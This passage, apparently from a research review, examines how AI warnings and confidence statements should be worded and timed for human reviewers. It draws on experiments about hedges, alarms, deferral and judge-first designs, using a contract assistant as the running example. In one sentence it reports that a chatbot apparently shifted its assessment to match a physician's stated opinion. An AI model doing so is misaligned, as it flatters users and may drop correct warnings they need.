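| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
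|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "I'm not 100% sure" as rarely as on "I'm not sure", even though it could literally mean 95% confidence. They relied on a phrase built around "most likely" as often as on "I am sure", 84% of the time. They treated the phrases more as either sure or unsure than as degrees of confidence. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. The word "maybe" may also explain much of the low reliance at the bottom of the table.

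In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. The AI was right half the time, so doubting its answers at random would have left accuracy unchanged. People's doubt must have led them to find out more. In the first-person group, they reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

People who saw first-person hedges also seem to have become warier of answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the impersonal group and 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. These comparisons are exploratory, and Kim and colleagues found no detectable difference in overall accuracy between the two kinds of hedge. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future. If the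 contract assistant attached "I'm not sure" to its weak notes, lawyers might therefore take its strong notes less seriously too.

Unlike those random hedges, a useful hedge varies with the chance that the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three language models. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They overestimated it when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers then wrote prompts that produced explanations with low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

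This experiment supports matching words to confidence, but it is not evidence that numbers work better than words, because its explanations used verbal hedges. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, nevertheless cites it in recommending "calibrated, quantitative terms". Better evidence for numbers comes from a study by Bansal and colleagues, described by Kim's team. People classified sentiment and answered questions better when they were shown a system's numerical confidence.

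Anyone who prefers to express confidence in words can at least test how people interpret the wording first. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a language model to write 50 versions of each answer, from highly confident to a refusal to reply, and people then annotated them. The maker of a contract assistant could similarly ask lawyers what probability each phrase conveys.

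Among numerical formats, "of 20 notes like this one, about 3 prove right" has an advantage over "15% confidence", though the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. Counts are known to help people who must calculate a positive predictive value (PPV) themselves, but here the note already gives the PPV. The problem with "15% confidence" is that it doesn't specify what the number refers to. The same ambiguity can arise with "I am 60% confident that…", which Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of examples for designers, offers as a possible hedge. In the contract, anyone can see that the 30 and the 45 don't match, so only the claim that the mismatch is a mistake is doubtful. A count of past notes that led to corrections makes it clear that the doubt is about that claim.

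### Which record to quote

Someone deciding whether to open a flagged file needs to know how often the flags are true, and a system's overall accuracy can mislead them even when the figure is correct. Flag A, the strong flag on a rare problem, comes from a detector that classifies about 95% of all cases correctly, but only 15.4% of its flags are true. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

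Even researchers can confuse these figures. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 students looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An automated system drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. It was right on 83% of images throughout, but its false alarm rate on mine-free images was 12% in one round and 24% in another. One group was told this rate before each round.

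In the round with more false alarms, the instructions gave the false-alarm rate as 24% of "the trials", but that was the rate among mine-free images only. The rate among all images was 12%. Participants had to judge whether a warning was a false alarm only when they saw a rectangle, and 21% of the rectangles were false alarms.

The informed group trusted the system more and was about equally ready to report a mine in both rounds. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the system raised more false alarms. But Knocton and colleagues found that the information did not help people tell mines from empty seabed. Both groups were worse at this in the round with more false alarms than in a later round without the system. Because 79% to 87% of the rectangles were correct, the experiment is weak evidence about alarms that are usually false.

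The record should also cover notes of the same kind as the one being shown. If 40% of all the assistant's notes lead to corrections, but only 15% of those about payment periods do, quoting the 40% for a payment-period note would make the lawyer overestimate the chance of a correction almost threefold. Narrower categories have smaller records, though. Three corrections in 20 notes are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%, while 30 in 200 are compatible with about 11% to 21%. With only 20 past notes, the assistant should give the count and make clear that the record is short.

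A warning's positive predictive value (PPV) does not show how strong the evidence is, so a lawyer who wants to combine the warning with other evidence also needs the base rate. Few people will do that calculation while reading a contract, so the base rate can go in a details panel.

### Two levels or several

A system can show every warning the same way or grade warnings by how likely they are to be true. Alarm researchers call a graded system a likelihood alarm. More levels carry more information, but people may use it badly.

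Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue for a plain yes or no. They asked 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to decide which loan applicants to approve. The applications were real, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time, and specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The AI used all the information the specialists saw and more. In the yes-or-no conditions, specialists learned only whether the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment was above a threshold.

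| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact probability | 69.8% |
| Yes or no, with a threshold of 30% | 68.8% |
| Yes or no, with a threshold of 50% | 73.8% |
| Yes or no, with a threshold of 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The yes-or-no message with a 50% threshold beat the exact probability by 4 points, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it. They tended to give their own judgment too much weight. A specialist with doubts might reject an applicant who scores 51%, but a "yes" groups that applicant with people who score 95%, so the doubts matter less. Withholding the exact probability helped here because it made specialists defer to a system that was more accurate than they were.

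The threshold has to be right, because at 30% or 70% the message was no better than having no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, in theory, the best threshold is usually close to the score at which someone who had only the AI's score would act. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals counted equally in their experiment, so that point was 50%. For the contract notes it would be 5%, but the experiment didn't test a threshold that low.

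In a fact-checking experiment where people could add knowledge of their own, Agarwal and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They estimate that showing the exact probability is the best policy whenever a person makes the decision, though a three-level display did as well in practice. Exact probabilities help because merging very different assessments lowers accuracy. With equal numbers of statements rated at 24% and 81%, people would be right about 76% of the time if they saw those ratings, but only about 63% of the time if they saw the average, about 52%, for every statement. Merging similar assessments reduces accuracy very little, since people were nearly as accurate when they saw 50% as when they saw 57%.

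The two results conflict less than they seem to. As Agarwal's team points out, the loan specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so letting the AI decide alone would have worked better than any display. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that the fact-checking analysis assumes people respond only to the probability a message conveys, an assumption that can fail when a person and an AI rely on the same information. The fact-checkers also saw a probability at every level, whereas the loan specialists saw "yes" or "no". That wording may explain part of the gain. In July 2025, Dreyfuss and Hoong were running further experiments in which people had private information.

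The lawyer has information the assistant lacks, such as what the two sides agreed by phone. Suppose 80 of 100 notes have a 6% chance of being right and the other 20 have a 50% chance. A display with one level can only give the average, about 15%. The lawyer then remembers a conversation that is five times as likely to have happened if the difference is intentional than if it isn't. That cuts 15% to about 3%, below the 5% threshold, so the lawyer skips the check every time. If the display separates the two groups, the same conversation cuts 6% to about 1% and 50% to about 17%, so the lawyer can skip the weak notes and still check the strong ones.

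When readers have knowledge of their own, it therefore seems better to use a few confidence levels, each with its own track record, than to say only "check this". A bare recommendation makes more sense when the reader has nothing to add, but then it is unclear why a person is making the decision.

### Colour and highlighting

Colours are a common way to show levels. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention a dental system that shows the risk of disease in three colours instead of as a probability. The fact-checking experiment also used a three-level display, but Agarwal and colleagues deliberately showed numbers to avoid framing effects, so it is not evidence for colour-coded warnings.

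Red and green can make a poor system look as authoritative as a good one. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products using a system that showed a red bar labelled "Sort out" or a green one labelled "Pass". The researchers designed the task so that people working alone would be right about 80% of the time. One system was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Students relied too little on the better system, but feedback after each decision improved this. They also relied on the weaker system, even with feedback.

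Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse. But some use of the weaker system was justified. If its errors were unrelated to the students' own, an ideal user could have gone from 80% to about 83% by combining the two sources. The experiment also can't show that the colours caused the misuse, because everyone saw the same kind of bar.

Highlighting has a clearer purpose when it shows where to look. Kim's team describes two encouraging experiments, one on computer code and one on search results, that highlighted the uncertain parts of a language model's output. But red highlighting made teachers harsher when they already suspected an essay. As a precaution, the contract assistant could mark the two payment periods in a neutral colour and keep red for notes that are usually right, though none of these experiments compared colours for weak warnings.

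### A reason, a quick check and a limit

Stating the reason for a warning helps readers avoid counting the same evidence twice. A lawyer who has already noticed the two payment periods cannot tell from "potential issues" that the warning is about them.

The reason should be short. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations, and longer ones made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so they may have judged the text by how thorough it looked. An experienced lawyer might be harder to impress. But Koch describes work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge when to hand a task to an AI, if they could see how its reasoning differed from their own. This is a reason to quote the two clauses rather than add a paragraph on why consistent payment terms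 matter.

The note should also give the quickest way to check whether the warning is correct. The strongest evidence for this comes from the simulated chemical plant, where people who could check an alarm in about eight seconds almost stopped ignoring alarms, even when nine in ten were false. A two-minute check takes much longer and may give a less clear result, so the effect could be smaller.

Finally, the note should state what the assistant did not examine. The breast-screening readers who missed cancers that an AI had not marked seem to have treated unmarked areas as safe. A lawyer could likewise assume that a contract with one note has only one possible problem. These experiments did not test whether a sentence about limits prevents this, and people may stop reading that sentence if every note repeats it word for word.

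### The rewritten note

With these changes, the message becomes:

> Clause 8 gives the customer 30 days to pay, but Schedule 2 gives 45. This may be a mistake. Of the last 200 notes about mismatched payment periods, 30 led to a correction. In most other cases, the parties intended the difference. You can check by seeing whether Schedule 2 covers the same goods as clause 8, which takes about two minutes. This note covers only payment periods. The assistant did not compare delivery dates or liability limits.

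The changes have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Change | Reason for it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The two clauses replace "potential issues" | The lawyer can see what is certain and whether it is new | Reasoning |
| "Significant legal and financial risk" is gone | The phrase describes a bad outcome without its likelihood | Reasoning, with support from research on extreme but weak evidence |
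| The note gives a chance of being right | Readers otherwise misjudge how reliable a message is | Experiments on verbal hedges and numerical confidence |
| The chance is a count of similar notes | The lawyer knows what the number refers to | Reasoning |
| The explanation is one sentence long | Extra length can raise confidence without raising accuracy | Experiment |
| The note includes a quick check | People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them easily | Experiments with much quicker checks |
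| The last lines state what the note leaves out | An unmarked clause may look safe | Reasoning from an experiment on breast screening |

Nobody has tested the whole note, and changes that help separately could interfere with each other. For instance, the last paragraph makes the note longer. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

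### Will people ignore it when it matters?

One objection to hedging is that busy people may treat a hedge as a reason to do nothing. The reliance figures make this a serious worry. If lawyers acted on only 4% of the contract notes, as people did with answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 200 notes would lead to about one correction instead of 30. Language models also seem to use such phrases often. "I'm not sure" appeared 2,338 times in the outputs that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined.

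In the medical experiment too, hedging lowered people's accuracy when the AI's answer was right, by about 4 points for a first-person hedge and about 12 for an impersonal one. When the answer was wrong, the hedges raised accuracy by about 8 and 15 points respectively. If the same effects held elsewhere, first-person hedges would do more harm than good once more than about 70% of the hedged answers were right, and impersonal ones once more than about 57% were. An assistant should therefore not hedge everything, but by these figures it should hedge a note that is right only 15% of the time.

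A doubtful warning is also easier to ignore than a doubtful answer, because someone who doubts an answer still has a question to settle and may look it up. The rewritten note therefore expresses doubt about whether there is a mistake, but not about whether to check. The lawyer learns that the difference is probably intentional and that a two-minute check will settle it. People in the chemical plant likewise checked alarms even though they knew most were false.

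Overstating the risk would probably get more attention at first. Agarwal and colleagues consider a similar policy, in which an AI exaggerates its probabilities because people underreact to them, and warn that the benefit may fade as people learn that the numbers are wrong. Lawyers checking contract notes would learn this quickly, since 17 of every 20 checks would find nothing.

The other objection is that hedges exist to protect the maker. A few of the 186 people who saw hedges in the medical experiment suspected this, and one thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility", but 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question properly. The suspicion is fair for some hedges. If every contract gets the line "this agreement may contain errors", the line has a likelihood ratio of one, so it cannot help anyone find an error, but the maker can point to it after any mistake. A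 claim that 30 of 200 similar notes led to corrections exposes the maker to more criticism, because customers can keep their own count and find that the claim is wrong.

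## When should the warning appear, and who should combine it with the other evidence?

A reviewer who sees a warning before opening a file may read the file differently. Designers can try to prevent this by changing when the warning appears, or by having someone or something else combine it with the other evidence. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs |
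|---|---|---|
| The warning comes first | Time, and the chance to catch problems the person would miss | The person examines the case with the warning in mind |
| The person judges first and sees the warning after | An opinion based on the case alone | People may not give up a judgment they have already made |
| The warning appears on request | People's freedom from interruption | People who suspect nothing have no reason to ask |
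| A notice says the AI is unsure, without its verdict | People's judgment from an unreliable verdict | Any information in the verdict, and people may misread the silence |
| A rule combines separate judgments | The independence of both judgments | More people's time, and less clarity about who is responsible |

### Making people think before they see advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

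In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the photographs. Depending on the condition, its suggestion appeared at once, after a click, after the participant's own answer, or after a 30-second wait. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

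| When the suggestion appeared | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 42% |
| At once | 8% | 56% |
| After a click, an answer or a wait | 27% | 57% |

People followed 64% of wrong suggestions without cognitive forcing and 48% with it, but forcing did not detectably improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. By these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only when fewer than about 79% of suggestions are right. That threshold is rough, but it suggests that forcing is more useful for doubtful warnings than for good ones.

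The three forms of forcing had similar effects, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people to answer first over making them wait briefly. People found these designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were clearest among people who enjoy demanding thought, so forcing could widen the gap between them and others.

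### Does committing first entrench a wrong opinion?

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags along with the image. The other eight made provisional diagnoses, then saw the flags and could revise their answers. Only 52% of the flags were right.

The radiologists who saw the flags at once agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who saw the flags only after making their diagnoses. That difference is weak evidence because there were so few participants, but a second comparison is stronger. A red triangle marked each finding that the AI rated at 60% or higher. A finding just above 60% is barely more likely to be real than one just below it, so a sudden rise in diagnoses at that point suggests that the triangle influenced people. Diagnoses rose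 there by 24 percentage points among those who saw the triangles at once and by 11 points in the other group. Much of the 11-point rise must have another cause, because that group changed very few of its diagnoses after seeing the triangles.

The group that judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This supports the objection that committing first entrenches wrong opinions. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, this group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was right much more often than wrong, so judging first brought no overall gain.

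Doctors in a later trial were more willing to change their minds. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a chatbot's opinion before or after giving their own. When the doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the chatbot's opinion, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The chatbot had compared the two opinions and commented on each, and the doctors then had to revise or confirm their answers. The veterinary radiologists got only flags and confidence scores, which may be why they revised so little.

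*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* also found that doctors whose first answer was correct rarely switched to a wrong one after seeing an AI's suggestion. So people can benefit from a second opinion and still keep most of their correct judgments.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing the AI first still worked at least as well as seeing it second. Physicians who saw the chatbot first averaged 85%, compared with 82% for those who saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the chatbot alone scored higher than physicians working without it, so sticking to a first opinion would do much less harm if the AI's warning were weak.

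The extra step need not take long. The veterinary radiologists averaged 189 seconds per image in one group and 191 in the other. The physicians took 631 seconds per case when the chatbot came first and 688 when it came second, a difference that could also be due to chance. That difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

### Leaving people to ask

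A warning shown only on request does not interrupt anyone, but the people who need it may not ask for it. Suppose that 100 files have a problem, reviewers suspect 60 of them unaided, and an AI would flag 90% of the suspected files and 90% of the rest. If reviewers ask only about files they already suspect, they will never see 36 of the 90 correct flags, and those 36 would have been the most useful because they concern problems nobody had noticed.

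A button that appears only when there is a warning doesn't solve this, because the button is then itself a warning. If the button appears on every file, its presence doesn't help people decide when to press it.

People readily ask when they know they need an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

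In two of the experiments, the AI's answer appeared either on request or automatically. The table shows the results for participants who were not paid for accuracy.

| How the AI's answer appeared | Declined to answer, without AI and with it | Correct, without AI and with it |
|---|---|---|
| On request | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% |
| Automatically | 35% and 1% | 27% and 7% |

Participants who had to press a button to see the AI's answer did so for about five of the six questions, so the button did little to protect them. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they requested it slightly less often, but those with access to AI still declined to answer only 7–8% of the time.

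Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable. But following it may have seemed reasonable to participants, who did not know that the questions had been chosen to fool it. The experiment also doesn't resolve the objection about missed warnings, because a reviewer who thinks a file is clean doesn't know that they need help, unlike someone who cannot name the colour of a uniform.

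### Saying only that the AI is unsure

An AI can also withhold a doubtful verdict and leave the case to a person, which researchers call deferral. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

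| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's verdict | About 57% |
| Both | About 59% |

The researchers selected photographs so that the AI's verdict was right half the time and carried no information, but people still used it. Compared with no message, a correct verdict raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. A correct verdict could help less because people already tended to agree with the AI on those photographs. Participants had reason to trust the AI because it had been right on nine of ten practice photographs.

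Bondi's team suspects that the deferral notice made people concentrate harder, but the team did not measure how long they spent. The result supports hiding a worthless verdict, but not an informative one that is usually wrong, such as flag A, the strong flag on a rare problem.

A notice can also mislead people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients with breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw all the predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was one of those replaced.

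| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Treated when not needed | Not treated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| The deferral notice | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The notice prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the missed treatment. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferring AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Even so, some may have taken the notice as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones.

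Hiding one prediction among several may therefore be riskier than hiding the only prediction. The line in the rewritten contract note about what the assistant did not check may also fail, even with readers who understand it.

Withholding advice on some decisions can also change how people treat an AI's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and got no advice on two of the decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups got equally good advice. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, acceptance of that advice was 53% with the selective AI and 38% with the AI that always advised. Among everyone else, it was 68% with the selective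 AI and 73% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

The selective AI had skipped decisions at random, so it gained credibility with confident users without giving better advice. But part of the effect may have another cause. On two of the earlier decisions, the group that always got advice was told to pick a particular good option even if they had already chosen an equally good one, which could have annoyed people who trusted their own judgment.

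### Combining separate judgments by a rule

An organisation can collect a person's judgment and the AI's separately and combine them by a fixed rule, instead of asking the person to weigh the AI's verdict. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each make a yes-or-no judgment without seeing the other's. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without advice.

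The researchers applied the rule to 41,809 existing human judgments in ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The rule was more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When people disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

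Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The table applies these figures to 1,000 cases.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Correct under the rule | Correct with AI as adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the person | 140 | 98 | 112 |
| Only the AI | 240 | 168 | 82 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 826 | 754 |

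The second person settles the 380 disagreements and gets 70% of them right. The rule does worse than an adviser when only the first person is right, but gains much more when only the AI is right.

By the same arithmetic, with a useless AI that is right half the time, the rule is right in 70% of cases, the same as one person alone. But a second person has to look at half of the cases for no benefit.

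The rule is also a poor choice when the AI is far better than people. In one dataset, people could barely tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones (51% correct), while the AI was right 87% of the time. If the AI's errors were unrelated to people's, the rule would be right only about 69% of the time. In three of the seven versions of this task that gave people explanations, advice beat the rule.

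The rule calls in a second person for 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the adviser arrangement uses only one person, so some of the rule's gain may come from the extra person. The results were also calculated without anyone using the rule to make these decisions. A tiebreaker who knows that the case is disputed might judge it differently.

Another objection is that a rule obscures who is responsible for a decision. One reply is that at least one person has independently chosen every final answer, and a record can show who. But in the 60 cases where the first person and the AI are both wrong, their agreement ends the review. An organisation would have to decide in advance who is responsible for those errors.

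Naming one responsible person does not guarantee careful checking either. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. People who were warned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but people who were reminded that they were responsible for the decision did not.

Yes-or-no voting does not account for how strong a warning is, and a rule based on probabilities would suit rare problems better. A reviewer could enter an estimate before seeing the flag, and software could then multiply the odds implied by that estimate by the flag's likelihood ratio. The weak flag B would raise a 3% estimate to 3.6%, still below the 5% threshold for a check in the earlier example. Flag A would raise the same estimate to 36%. The software would give each flag the right weight only if the reviewer's estimates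 were calibrated and the likelihood ratio reflected only the information the flag added to those estimates.

### When the user has no opinion yet

Most of these arrangements assume that someone has examined a case and can judge it. A person who asks a chat assistant whether a contract is safe to sign may not have read it closely. If the assistant required an opinion first, the person would often just guess, and might then be reluctant to abandon the guess. Showing warnings only on request would not work well either, because the person doesn't know what to ask about.

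For such a user, the assistant should normally give the warning without being asked. It should put the evidence before the verdict, as the rewritten contract note does, so that the user can form an opinion about something specific. This recommendation is based on reasoning, since none of these experiments tested weak warnings in a chat.

The best time for help also depends on how long the user has. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to write an essay defending a decision, based on conflicting documents. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, with a chat assistant available for all, part or none of that time. Higher scores mean better-supported arguments.

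| When the assistant was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People in a hurry did better with early help, while people with more time tended to do better if they started alone. The differences within the 30-minute column could be chance, but the effect of timing clearly depended on how much time people had. With 30 minutes, people who got the assistant late also wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it, so starting alone did not make them less open to other views. An assistant could therefore give urgent warnings immediately and suggest that unhurried users read the documents first.

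Some users arrive with an opinion, and a chat assistant may adapt its assessment to match. Everett and colleagues told their chatbot to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so. A safer design would have the model assess the case before it receives the user's opinion and show any warning afterwards. Otherwise, the assistant might drop a correct warning because the user had already said nothing was wrong.

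## How can a way of presenting warnings be tested?

A test of the rewritten contract note, or of any other warning, would have to measure separately how much weight people give the flag and whether they keep using their own evidence. The experiment proposed here combines methods from earlier studies. It starts with an artificial task because only an artificial task lets a researcher calculate the right answer for every judgment.

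### An experiment with known answers

Participants audit invented suppliers, some of whom overcharge. A computer picks the ones who overcharge at random. The probability that a supplier overcharges is 5%, 20% or 50%, and participants can see it. Each supplier has a file of 12 invoices. Round amounts make up 60% of the invoices from suppliers who overcharge and 40% of those from honest suppliers. Each round amount therefore multiplies the odds of overcharging by 1.5, and each other amount divides them by 1.5. A file with eight round amounts and four others has a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

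A participant sees six of a supplier's twelve invoices at once and estimates the probability that the supplier overcharges. They then see a detector's verdict, "flagged" or "not flagged", and can open the other six invoices, each of which takes three seconds to load, before giving a final probability. The researcher can see how the estimate changes after the verdict and how many more invoices the participant opens.

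Three detectors supply the verdicts. They classify 55%, 65% and 80% of suppliers of each kind correctly, which gives their flags likelihood ratios of 1.22, 1.86 and 4. Participants see these accuracy rates. The errors are random, so the verdict never repeats information from the file, and the researcher varies the detector independently of the file and the base rate. The task includes both low-precision flags and weak ones. At a base rate of 5%, a flag from the best detector is right only 17% of the time, while at a base rate of 50%, a flag from the worst detector is right 55% of the time.

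Participants' answers can count as errors only if they had enough information to work out the best decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information to do this. In one of the paper's examples, people learn that an AI predicts flight delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. If the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, its warning means a 31% chance of delay when 10% of flights are late and an 80% chance when half are, so someone who ignores the warning could be right.

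Payment should reward honest probabilities. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the chance of winning a bonus is one minus the squared error. Someone who believes the probability is 20% has an 84% chance of winning if they say so, 80% if they say 0%, and 75% if they say 50%. Kovach and colleagues used such a rule and paid for one randomly chosen answer, which was equally likely to be a first or a final one, so participants had a reason to answer both carefully. Their sliders had no starting position, since one could have influenced the answers. They told participants only that honest answers paid best, because earlier research had found that detailed explanations of such rules can make answers less truthful.

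The quadratic rule does little to discourage misreporting when a problem is rare. Someone who believes the probability is 5% but reports 10% lowers their chance of winning by only a quarter of a percentage point, although they have roughly doubled the odds. A logarithmic rule penalizes such errors more, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit unless the researcher sets one.

### Six groups of participants

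| Group | What participants see | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | The file alone | How people use their own evidence without help |
| Current presentation | The warning as it looks now | Whether the new version is an improvement |
| New presentation | The redesigned warning | The main result |
| Uninformative flag | The new design, with a detector that is right half the time | The effect of seeing any warning at all |
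| Human source | The new design, with the verdict attributed to a person | The effect of the AI label |
| No first judgment | The new design, shown with the first six invoices | The effect of asking for an early opinion |

The last group is necessary because asking people for a first judgment prompts them to think before they see advice. If this group's final answers differ from the main group's, the main group's results won't apply to a product that shows warnings immediately.

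The researcher can avoid deceiving the human-source group by giving a person and an AI system the same clue, for example one that is right 65% of the time, and having each turn it into a verdict. The human and AI labels are then both true, and participants can see the same accuracy figures under either label.

Each participant should see only one presentation, because a hedge on one message can change how people treat the next. When participants are scarce, a researcher may have to accept that risk. Agarwal and colleagues had the same radiologists work both with and without AI because recruiting enough for separate groups would have cost too much. In one version of the experiment, radiologists read the same patient's X-ray more than once, with at least two weeks between readings. The order of the conditions had no detectable effect on the quality of diagnoses, but radiologists got faster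 as they learned the software. If the AI had always come second, the speed they gained from practice would have looked like an effect of the AI.

### Two coefficients

The main analysis fits this equation to the final answers:

log-odds of final belief = k + a × log-odds of base rate + c × strength of own evidence + w × strength of flag

The last two terms use the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, with a plus sign for evidence of overcharging and a minus sign for evidence of honesty. The constant k measures any general tendency to suspect or trust suppliers. Someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly and read every invoice would have a, c and w equal to one. If w is above one, people give the flag too much weight. If c is lower than in the no-flag group, the flag has led people to give less weight to their own evidence.

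Suppose the researcher tests two designs, a banner across the top of the file and a note beside the invoices. The table shows invented average answers for a base rate of 50% and the detector that is right 65% of the time.

| Round amounts in the file | Verdict | Correct belief | With the banner | With the side note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | Flagged | 90.4% | 80.7% | 87.2% |
| 8 of 12 | Not flagged | 73.2% | 54.8% | 66.3% |
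| 4 of 12 | Flagged | 26.8% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| 4 of 12 | Not flagged | 9.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% |

Going from "not flagged" to "flagged" should raise the log-odds by 1.24. With the banner and eight round amounts, belief rises from 54.8% to 80.7%, an increase of 1.24 in log-odds. The side note also raises the log-odds by 1.24, so both designs have a flag coefficient of 1.0 and pass the first test.

Going from four round amounts to eight should raise the log-odds by 3.24. Suppose that in the no-flag group, belief rises from 21.5% to 78.5%, or 2.59 in log-odds, so people give their own evidence 0.8 of its proper weight. With the side note, that coefficient stays at 0.8. With the banner, belief for flagged suppliers rises only from 45.2% to 80.7%, or 1.62 in log-odds, so the coefficient falls to 0.5 and the banner fails the second test.

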